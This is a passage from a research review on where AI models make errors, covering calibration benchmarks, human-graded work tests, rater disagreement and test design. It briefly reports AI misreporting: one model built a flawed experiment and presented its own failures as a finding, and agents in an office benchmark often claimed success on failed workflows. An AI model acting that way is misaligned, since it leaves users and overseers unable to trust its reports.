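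Errors were still more common on the problems that models rated hardest. With the irrelevant passage, models got 68% of those wrong, compared with 51% of the ones they rated easiest. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the view that errors are concentrated on hard cases, but it does show that a model's own rating of "easy" doesn't justify leaving its answer unchecked, at least on problems like these.

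Akimitsu adds that a human reviewer is least likely to check these problems, which the models rated as easy, but the study included no human reviewers, and few people would call graduate microeconomics easy. The phrase "more confident" in the title also slightly overstates the evidence. It refers to the models rating the problems with the irrelevant passage as easier than the clean ones, by an average of 0.18 points on the ten-point scale. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. The loss of accuracy is much better established and should worry anyone who pastes a whole email thread into a chatbot to ask about one line.

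### What people infer from a right answer

People decide which questions to ask a model partly from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) show in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* that a better model can therefore serve its users worse. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The user sees the first model's limits and asks it only arithmetic questions, so every answer is right. The second model seems good at mathematics in general, so the user asks it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, a third of its answers are wrong.

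Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalize by collecting 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated the chance that a model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimates. When they did, their revisions were regular enough for a small language model to predict, and they revised more after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

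Vafa and colleagues then used those predictions to score eight models on how well their results matched people's expectations. If *b* is the expected chance of success, a right answer scores *b* points and a wrong answer scores α(1 − *b*), where α sets how much wrong answers count. Dividing by the maximum puts the score between 0 and 1. An α of 1 represents a user who relies on a model whenever its chance of success seems above 50%, and an α of 99 represents one who requires 99%. GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight when α was 1 (0.569) and the lowest when α was 99 (0.379).

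This result is only thin evidence that stronger models mislead people more when the stakes are high, though it is often taken to show that. All eight scores for the cautious user lie between 0.379 and 0.392. At an α of 99, almost the whole score comes from questions that the model got wrong, so a score of 0.38 means that people would have expected it to get those questions right a little over 60% of the time. Seeing one answer therefore gave people hardly any idea of where a model would fail, whether it was GPT-4 or one of the weakest models.

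In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people misjudge which problems are easy for AI because they assume that what is difficult for humans is also difficult for AI. They call this human projection. They tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but whether it solved a problem was not correlated with how many people failed it. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find harder, although the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted a human's results. They also lost more faith in it when it failed a problem that people find easy than when it failed one that people find hard.

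Experience did not fully correct this misjudgment. In another experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw each time whether their choice succeeded. People were right on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when it appeared as an anonymous black box. On ten problems of each kind, using the AI for everything gives about 1.2 fewer right answers out of 20 than the best policy, while using people for everything gives 4.3 fewer.

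Projection can also make people reject a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot that is usually accurate. Asked which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. Of the parents who saw the stranger kind of mistake, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable kind.

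Other research has found similar misjudgments. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they do not. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf were closer to what humans chose than to what GPT-4o chose. That experiment concerned preferences, which have no right answer, but it shows the same habit of treating the AI as a kind of person.

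The most recent experiment complicates this account because it found no clear evidence that errors on easy tasks put people off more than errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that failed to draw one, three or five of ten diagrams correctly. The failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, and their bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be as large as that of two extra errors. Participants also may not have seen a diagram with seven boxes as much harder than one with three.

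### How good a guide human difficulty is

The studies differ on whether human difficulty predicts a model's errors. Zhou and colleagues found strong correlations in nearly all cases, while Dreyfuss and Raux found none. The range of difficulty tested probably explains much of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues used additions of up to 100 digits, where anyone would expect errors, while Dreyfuss and Raux's school problems covered a much narrower range. A user may therefore be right that a very hard question is riskier than a trivial one, but have little idea which of two ordinary questions is riskier.

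Experts can be better at judging which cases are easy for a model. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. The models' accuracy clearly tracked human experts' ratings of how difficult each question was and whether a prediction was feasible, but it did not track the models' own ratings.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that AI models lack some of the abilities behind human performance, such as monitoring one's own work and correcting course, so human intuitions about how a model's behavior carries over from task to task are "dramatically off the mark". But people and models do share some failures. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday reasoning problems and found that the same changes led both people and 46 open models to make mistakes. Knowing that people find a question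 easy doesn't help a user who would make the same mistake as the model.

The two views agree on more than their supporters sometimes suggest. Zhou and colleagues' results support the claim that errors become more common on hard cases and that models answer anyway. The results differ from the previous view on whether the other cases are safe and whether users can identify the dangerous ones. Even if no region is safe, hard cases are much riskier. In the thousand-case example, a user would have to check about 50 easy answers to find one error, but only two or three hard ones.

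## The view that better models are closing the gap

Most of the failures described in the previous two sections came from models that have since been replaced. Optimists argue that hard cases are usually hard only for the models of their time, and that the next models get many of them right. If so, errors on today's hard cases should become as rare as errors in three-digit addition are now.

### From 8% to 74%

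The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam. It contains 2,500 expert-written questions from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, each with a short answer that a program can grade. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone supports in hummingbirds. When the test came out in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scored 53%, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, although it refused 9% of the questions. Digital Pakistan reported that its successor, Fable 5.1, reached 65.0% in September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 74.2% for Fable 5.2 in November.

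The comparison somewhat overstates the newer models' improvement, because the last two scores come from models that could use tools such as web search, and the 8% comes from a model that could not. The test's makers had also kept only questions that the models of the time got wrong, but that cannot explain why later models get most of them right. Leaked answers might explain part of the rise, because the questions have been public since 2025.

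An open problem in mathematics has no answer key that could have leaked. A model can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a computer check that every step follows from the ones before. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that in November 2026, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI-made proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. The written version runs to 1,147 pages. Open problems like this one had defeated human experts, so they are clearly hard, and the computer check establishes that the reasoning is sound. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what physicists intend.

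A proof checker also makes failed attempts nearly harmless. Suppose a model finds a valid proof on 2% of its independent attempts. In 200 attempts, with the checker discarding failures, it has a 98% chance of producing at least one valid proof. A user who asks the same model an equally hard question without a checker gets one attempt, with a 98% chance of a wrong answer. A solved open problem is therefore strong evidence of what a model can achieve, but weak evidence of how often its first answer to a hard question is right. Exam scores are better evidence of that because wrong answers lower them.

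### Better confidence

Better models might also give a clearer warning when they are likely to be wrong. To test this, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. There were fifty questions of each of four types:

- Spatial questions describe a physical scene. One asks where a marble is after somebody puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table.
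- Mathematics questions require several exact steps, so a single rounding error gives a plausible wrong answer.
- Word-lookup questions ask for a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel.
- Unknowable questions concern facts that nobody could work out from elsewhere, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

The researchers scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so an answer given at 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is right and 0.8² = 0.64 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and overstating confidence makes the average score worse. If a model's real chance of being right is 60%, it scores 0.24 on average by stating 60% and 0.33 by stating 90%. Guessing at random among four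 options and stating 25% each time gives an average of 0.1875.

The table also gives the calibration error, which does not measure how much a model knows. To calculate it, the researchers sorted each model's answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands.

| | Right | Brier score | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 12.4 |
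| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 34.4 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 74.9% | 0.141 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75.8% | 0.121 | 7.6 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 5.3 |

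The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is the best evidence here for the optimistic view. Accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, but the calibration error halved, so the newer model's confidence was a much better guide to which answers to check. The newer model matched the human volunteer, who had internet access but only a minute per question.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues also conclude that larger models and more reasoning improve calibration. The evidence for that is weaker, because the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than the smaller Sonnet 4.5 but a larger calibration error (14.1 points against 11.0), and Gemini 2.5 Pro likewise had a slightly larger calibration error than Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5's Brier score improved between low and standard reasoning and then stopped improving. Its calibration error varied by about a point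 across the three settings, which could be chance. (Reasoning models do have a smaller hard-easy effect on some other tests, which a later section covers.)

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, was among the newest Google models tested and had the worst score of all. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either around 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little connection with whether it was right. Stating 25% for every answer would have given it a Brier score of 0.339, better than the 0.367 it got, so a user would have lost nothing by ignoring its confidence.

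The better models made a milder mistake on the unknowable questions. They usually stated 25% confidence but guessed right far more often than that, perhaps because some colours are more common on kiosks than others. This underconfidence makes a user do some unnecessary checking, whereas overconfidence can lead the user to accept a wrong answer.

Newer models are not always more reliable on facts. Claude Opus 5 is newer and cheaper than Fable 5, but *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes it as more prone to hallucination and worse at recalling facts. A developer's newest model may be a cheaper alternative to its best one, so a user who switches to it may get more errors.

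### Work that a person has to grade

Critics of the optimistic view reply that progress is clearest on problems where a program can check the answer. Developers can train a model on thousands of these problems and automatically reward each success. A person has to judge a research plan or a chart for a report, and results on such tasks are less impressive.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on work that its own staff do regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the results from October 2026. Graders marked each piece of work against a list of requirements that an employee would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but a person would still have had to reject or revise the work on every task.

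Hong and colleagues caution that the 65% may come mostly from the easier requirements, which would be the thousand-case problem inside a single piece of work. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, though its own setup caused them. Someone reading only the finished report could easily have believed that finding.

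Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but when people graded their work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. The models also tended to settle for their first attempt and to prefer their own output to better human work, which suggests that asking a model to review itself is a poor way to find the remaining errors.

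Similar overall scores can hide differences between subjects, even subjects that programs can grade. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a 164. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164.

A model can meet most requirements on average and still rarely meet all of them on the same task. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 84% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all of them on only 3% of tasks. On AA-Briefcase, a test built from the emails, transcripts and data files of long office projects, Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on just 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. How much the failures on the other 97% matter depends on which criteria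 the model missed. A badly labelled chart takes a minute to fix, but a wrong conclusion may make a report worse than no report.

But models are also improving on work that programs can't grade. The Remote Labor Index gives models real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animation, and human evaluators compare the results with a professional's work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and that Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes a further large gain for Fable 5.2. Epoch has also removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing solved tasks keeps a test useful, but scores can then stay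 flat even as models improve.

Mowshowitz also notes that the cheaper Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, two tests in which a judge grades the finished work. The order of the top models depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on GDPx, a set of 206 difficult professional tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, the reverse of Epoch's order. Safety filters lowered both scores. The scores are low but rising quickly, as the best was 12% when the test came out earlier that month.

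The errors that remain may be less obvious than the old ones. An unworkable research plan, for example, is harder to recognize than an invented court case. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the model's weak spots are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. This slightly overstates the progress, since the best model of late 2026 still fails some of the elementary prompts in Humanity's First Exam.

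A model also may not report that it has failed. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers office workflows across several applications. In one analysis of older models, between 72% and 91% of failed workflows ended with the model reporting success. Switching to a different company's model may not help much. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* found that when two models from different labs failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%.

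### When the questions get harder too

A falling error rate helps most if users keep asking the same kinds of question, but they may respond to a better model by giving it harder work. Mowshowitz recommends Fable 5.2 for the sort of task that "raises your ambitions" and expects it to add little on everyday requests. Anthropic advises using Opus 5.5 by default and Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects. Neither recommendation measures what people ask, but both suggest that the strongest models get an unusually hard mix of questions.

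Suppose a new model halves both error rates in the thousand-case example, to 1% on easy cases and 22.5% on hard ones. With the same 900 easy and 100 hard questions, the user gets about 32 wrong answers instead of 63. But if the user starts asking 250 hard questions in every thousand, the total rises to about 64, roughly the same as with the old model. About 56 of those errors are on hard cases, compared with 45 of the original 63.

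This user has still gained something, because the new model answers about 194 hard questions correctly and the old one answered 55. Whether the extra hard questions were worth asking depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Each one has a 77.5% chance of a right answer and a 22.5% chance of a wrong one. If the user accepts every answer without checking, asking is worthwhile on average only if a wrong answer does less than about 3.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. With the old model, the limit was about 1.2 times.

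Many uses fall within the new limit, such as writing a first draft that the user intends to rewrite anyway. A lawyer who saves half an hour on a hard point of law but risks a court sanction is probably far outside it. If a mistake does 50 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model would have to be right on about 98% of the hard questions for that lawyer to break even without checking. A wrong answer that the user catches wastes only the time spent on it. This is why a model that is right 77.5% of the time can be dangerous for legal advice, even though one that fails 98% of the time can still be useful for finding proofs.

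## The view that contested cases often have no single right answer

The three previous views assume that somebody can say which of a model's answers are wrong. That may be impossible on contested cases, where informed people disagree. Test designers usually take the answer that most raters chose and mark every other answer as an error. Critics argue that this counts human disagreement as model failure. If a model gives the answer that four out of ten raters chose, and the other six chose another, its answer is in the minority, but whether it is also wrong depends on the question. On this view, the model's fault, if any, is presenting a disputed matter as settled.

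Researchers long treated disagreement among raters as noise and removed it by taking a vote. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), earlier work found that the disagreement often comes from real ambiguity in the text. In one common task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, disagreement persists as researchers collect more ratings. If it came only from occasional mistakes, more ratings would leave one answer clearly ahead. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared AI answers. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

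Raters can still make errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes raters who disagree about the correct answer from raters who report their beliefs unreliably. A majority vote is a sensible remedy for unreliable reporting, but when beliefs differ it merely hides the minority view.

### A question that splits raters 70 to 30

Suppose 70% of qualified raters answer yes to a question and 30% answer no. A model that always answers yes will disagree with a randomly chosen rater 30% of the time without making any mistake. No model can do better, because one that answers yes with probability *q* disagrees with a random rater with probability 0.3*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*), or 0.7 − 0.4*q*, which is lowest when *q* is 1. In general, the lowest possible disagreement rate is one minus the share of raters who give the most common answer.

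Suppose raters are unanimous on 800 of a test's 1,000 questions and split 70 to 30 on the other 200. If the answer key uses one randomly chosen rater's answer for each question, the best possible score is about 94%. A model that scores 93% disagrees with the key on 70 questions, but even the best possible model would disagree on about 60.

Using the majority's answer as the key would remove this ceiling if the test had enough raters, but many tests have only three per question. Three raters drawn from the 70–30 population will mostly answer no about 22% of the time. The test would then mark the model wrong for giving the answer most of the population prefers.

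The measure also determines which behavior looks best on such a question:

| Model's behavior | Disagrees with a random rater | Disagrees with the population's majority | Gap from the human proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| Says yes 70% of the time | 42% | 30% | 0 points |
| Always says no | 70% | 100% | 70 points |

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimated how much of a small, older model's error comes from this ceiling. The model labels texts with 27 emotions or as neutral. Inoshita concluded that at least about a third of its errors were unavoidable, a cautious figure that allows for mistakes by the human raters. The exact share is uncertain because each text had only about 3.4 raters, and estimates ranged from 38% to an impossible 103% depending on the method. Counting all the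 raters' disagreement as unavoidable would make the model look too good, since up to two thirds of its errors may be avoidable.

### Moral dilemmas from Reddit

Some moral questions may have no single right answer. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother die. Most models' answers varied on the ambiguous scenarios, but several of the large commercial models of the time, including GPT-4, usually clearly favored one option. Such preferences may not be very firm, since adding irrelevant material to these scenarios generally shifted models' answers more in the ambiguous ones than in the clear ones (*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, 2026).

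*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models with the full range of human verdicts on posts from AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Because models learn from a great deal of Reddit text, the researchers had a model rewrite each post and dropped every post it still recognized as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, or about 32 each.

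The researchers defined consensus as the share of commenters on the more popular side, from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for unanimity. They asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the share of model verdicts that called the behavior acceptable with the share of human verdicts that did. The GPT models differed from people by about 25 percentage points on average. A panel that drew its answers from all the models came closest, at 22 points.

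The models' judgments were close to people's when consensus was above 0.9. Near an even split, the gap grew to about 30 points for the panel and 34 for the GPT models. Even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time on these dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

Much of this pattern follows from how the gap is measured. A model that always gave the majority verdict would have a gap of at most 10 points where consensus is above 0.9, but 40 to 50 points where consensus is between 0.5 and 0.6. The study therefore shows that models do not reproduce the spread of human opinion, but it does not show that they judge contested dilemmas badly.

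Models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 groups. The models' ten most common groups made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. A crowd of strangers will naturally raise more considerations than a few models answering repeatedly. But someone asking for moral advice may hope to hear a consideration they have missed, and a model that keeps returning to autonomy is less likely to provide one.

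Russo and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a few values to each prompt, chosen at random but weighted by how often people raise them on that topic, and telling the model to judge by those values. The gap fell from 22 points to 8 overall, and from 31 to 5 on the dilemmas with the least consensus. The ten most common values' share of mentions fell to 51.3%. The remedy might work less well elsewhere, because the added values came from the same forum as the verdicts the models had to match. It also helps only across many answers. Someone who asks once gets a verdict based on a few randomly chosen values, with no sign that another draw might have reversed it.

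### Presenting a disputed matter as settled

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model can handle disagreement. It can set out the range of views people hold, answer from a perspective the user specifies, or give each answer as often as people give it. A user who asks one question can benefit from the first two, but cannot see whether the model's answers to all users are in the right proportions.

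Models tend to make the same recommendation to everyone. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and asked ten people which action they preferred. Where people split evenly, a model's repeated answers favored the same action more than 91% of the time on average. Ten models from different families agreed with one another more than 83% of the time, so switching to another chatbot would seldom have produced a different recommendation. However, the prompt told the models to commit to one action, so the study doesn't show whether they would otherwise have said there was no single right answer.

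Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 medical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Each offered two recommendations that were both medically reasonable but served different values. Twenty-five US physicians answered every dilemma, and in 24 of the 50 neither option had more than 70% support. Twelve models each answered every dilemma ten times. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the dilemmas, and its consistency was almost unrelated to how divided the physicians were.

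When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one option. The explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, but the models resolved the conflict between them the same way each time.

Consistency is not a fault in itself. Each physician answered each dilemma only once, and a physician who answered ten times might well have been as consistent as the models. The priorities of eight of the twelve models also fell within the range found among individual physicians. Chandak and colleagues are more concerned about scale, because a patient can see a second doctor, but if a hospital uses one model for every patient, they all get advice with the same leaning. GPT-5.2 and three other models gave much less weight to the patient's autonomy than the physicians did, though this estimate depends partly on how the researchers labelled the values in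 each case.

Disagreement among people does not explain every case where a model departs from their judgment. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' study, some frontier models recommended the opposite of what most people preferred in 15% to 20% of the cases where at least eight of the ten people agreed. In one case, a user had five minutes to buy a trip to Iceland in a flash sale and had not checked their savings or work schedule. Everyone preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking immediately because "life's too short". A few people might defend that advice, but the case is not evenly balanced.

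### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can also agree with people without sharing their reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 items from ETHICS, an existing test of moral judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of the items. For some types of item, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list.

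In one item, the question is whether a driver is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All three people and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, but every model called it morally wrong. Across the items about excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

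The difference could matter on a new case. If the driver had said "No, because I borrowed this car," the excuse would be just as irrelevant, but borrowing the car would not be wrong. A model that rejected the first excuse only because of the theft might accept this one. Machidon and colleagues did not test such variations, and they caution that the reasons a model states may not be what produced its verdict.

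People also disagree a good deal about reasons. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of moral principles that two judges both chose by the number that either chose. In everyday cases of wrongdoing, the overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. For excuses, it was 0.27 and 0.24. The models' reasons therefore differed from a person's only somewhat more than another person's did. The three leading models overlapped much more with one another, at 0.69 for wrongdoing and 0.48 for excuses, so a reason shared by three models has weaker support than one shared by three people.

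### Models that decline to commit

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favorable picture of how models handle disagreement. The study used 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with a majority opinion and a dissent. Three annotators with legal training answered 14 questions about the philosophy of each opinion, such as whether it interprets the law by its text or by its purpose. They could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". Any two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time.

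Ten models from 2026 answered the same questions. The researchers sorted mismatches between models and annotators into three types: the two chose opposite sides, the model said "hard to say" where the annotator chose a side, or the model chose a side where the annotator did not. For seven models, the most common mismatch was the model declining to choose. All ten also declined more often when the annotators were more divided. Both results are evidence against the claim that models are confidently wrong on contested cases, at least in this task.

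They do so only up to a point, because the three exceptions, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, most often chose the opposite side from the annotator. These exceptions include the most capable OpenAI and Anthropic models in the comparison, so more capable models may not be more cautious. The question format probably also encouraged caution. Zheng and colleagues offered "hard to say" as one of three answers, whereas Chandak and colleagues only stopped requiring a choice, and their models still chose.

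The types of mismatch also depend on how often a model answers "hard to say". If the three annotators give three different answers, a model will match exactly one of them whatever it answers. If it answers "hard to say", both of its mismatches count as declining to choose. If it picks a side, one counts as an opposite reading and the other as overconfidence. The seven models' mismatches may look mild partly because the models often chose "hard to say".

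### Disputes of value, interpretation and fact

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what moral disagreement proves. Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, cites Sextus Empiricus, who concluded from it that nothing is good or bad by nature. Kolbel, in *Faultless disagreement*, defends the view that there can be disputes in which neither side is mistaken, and notes that most people believe such disputes occur, at least over matters of taste.

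The philosopher Crispin Wright sets out a short argument that this common belief is, on the face of it, incoherent. Suppose you accept a claim, I deny it, and neither of us is mistaken. If the claim is true, I am mistaken to deny it, and if it is not true, you are mistaken to accept it, so one of us must be mistaken. Kolbel avoids this conclusion by adopting a form of relativism.

A test designer can leave this debate open and ask only whether any evidence or shared standard could show that the minority raters are wrong. If nothing could, marking a model wrong for agreeing with them is arbitrary. The answer differs for disputes of value, interpretation and fact.

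The psychiatric case is a dispute about values. Two physicians may agree on the patient's condition and on the likely result of each option, and still disagree about how much freedom to give up for safety. A model can get the facts of such a case wrong or leave out one side, but a 60–40 vote among physicians doesn't make its recommendation an error.

Disputes of interpretation concern what a text means or which category a case belongs to. The text rules out some readings but may leave several open. An authority can then settle the matter for practical purposes, as the Supreme Court does for US law. Zheng and colleagues also asked models to answer the central legal question in each case. Without any information about the judge, the models gave the majority's answer 91% of the time, probably because they had memorized the ruling. Given a profile of a dissenting judge's legal philosophy, they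 correctly predicted that judge's answer 41% of the time, compared with 9% without the profile.

A user can therefore ask what the law is now, and a model that answers by presenting the dissent as current law has made an error, because that question has a right answer. The user can also ask which judges in the same case interpreted the statute better, and that question may remain open for decades.

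Factual disputes are different because one side can be wrong no matter how evenly experts are divided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student couple who disagree about whether top grades are harder to get in economics or in philosophy, and also about whether to move in together. Grade records could answer the first question but not the second. Likewise, if radiologists split 70 to 30 over whether a shadow on a scan is cancer, the patient still either has cancer or does not. The 70% ceiling on how often a model can agree with a randomly chosen radiologist therefore does not limit how often the model can be right.

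Many practical questions combine these types. Whether a patient should have an operation depends on a fact, the risk of complications, and on a preference, how much the patient minds living with the symptoms. A model that recommends surgery could be wrong about the risk even if the final choice has no single right answer.

### When the answer arrives later

The outcome of a disputed factual question sometimes becomes known later. Researchers can then score the answers that people and models gave beforehand against the outcome instead of against a vote.

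Suppose radiologists split 70 to 30 on each of 100 scans, and biopsies later show that the majority was right on 60 of them. Model A's answers always matched the majority's. Model B's answers matched the minority's on 30 scans and were right on 25 of those.

| | Agrees with a random radiologist | Agrees with the majority | Right according to the biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 100% | 60% |
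| Model B | 58% | 70% | 80% |

Model B looks much worse when scored against the radiologists, and its disagreements with the majority look like errors on hard cases. When scored against the biopsies, it ranks above the other model. Different biopsy results could just as well have shown that model B's disagreements were mistakes, so nobody can determine the number of errors on contested cases from human votes alone.

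Later events can also help show what kind of dispute it was. If the two sides agree once they learn a missing fact, they were probably disagreeing about that fact. If they accept the same facts and still disagree, the remaining dispute is probably about values or interpretation. Agreement alone is weaker evidence, since experts may also agree because of fashion or pressure. A court ruling shows which answer now has legal force and who predicted it, but it doesn't prove that the losing side reasoned badly.

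Resolved cases may also differ from unresolved ones. Doctors usually take a biopsy when a scan looks suspicious enough to justify the risk, so a model's accuracy on patients who had a biopsy may be a poor guide to its accuracy on those who didn't.

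## Ways of separating easy items from hard ones in a test

The size of the accuracy gap between easy and hard items depends partly on how a test's designer separates them. Designers can use human results, rater agreement, difficulty built into the items, whether earlier models failed an item, or a statistical model fitted to many test-takers' results. Each method has its own bias, and some can produce a gap even when the AI being tested has no particular weakness.

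### Human results and item response theory

The simplest method is to give the items to people and measure the share who answer each one correctly. Classical test theory measures easiness this way, as *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) explains. That share depends on who took the test. If a school gives a hard worksheet to its strongest class and an easy one to its weakest, the average may be 70% on both. Experts can rate items without a trial, but they are guessing what other people will find difficult. Both methods estimate difficulty for people, which can be a poor guide to which ordinary questions a model gets wrong, as Dreyfuss and Raux found with ChatGPT 3.5.

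Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, tries to separate the difficulty of the items from the ability of whoever answered them. In its common two-parameter form, the chance of a right answer is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

- θ (theta) is the ability of the person or model.
- *b* is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. When θ equals *b*, the chance is 50%.
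- *a* is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance rises as ability passes *b*.
- exp is the exponential function, so exp(−1) is about 0.37.

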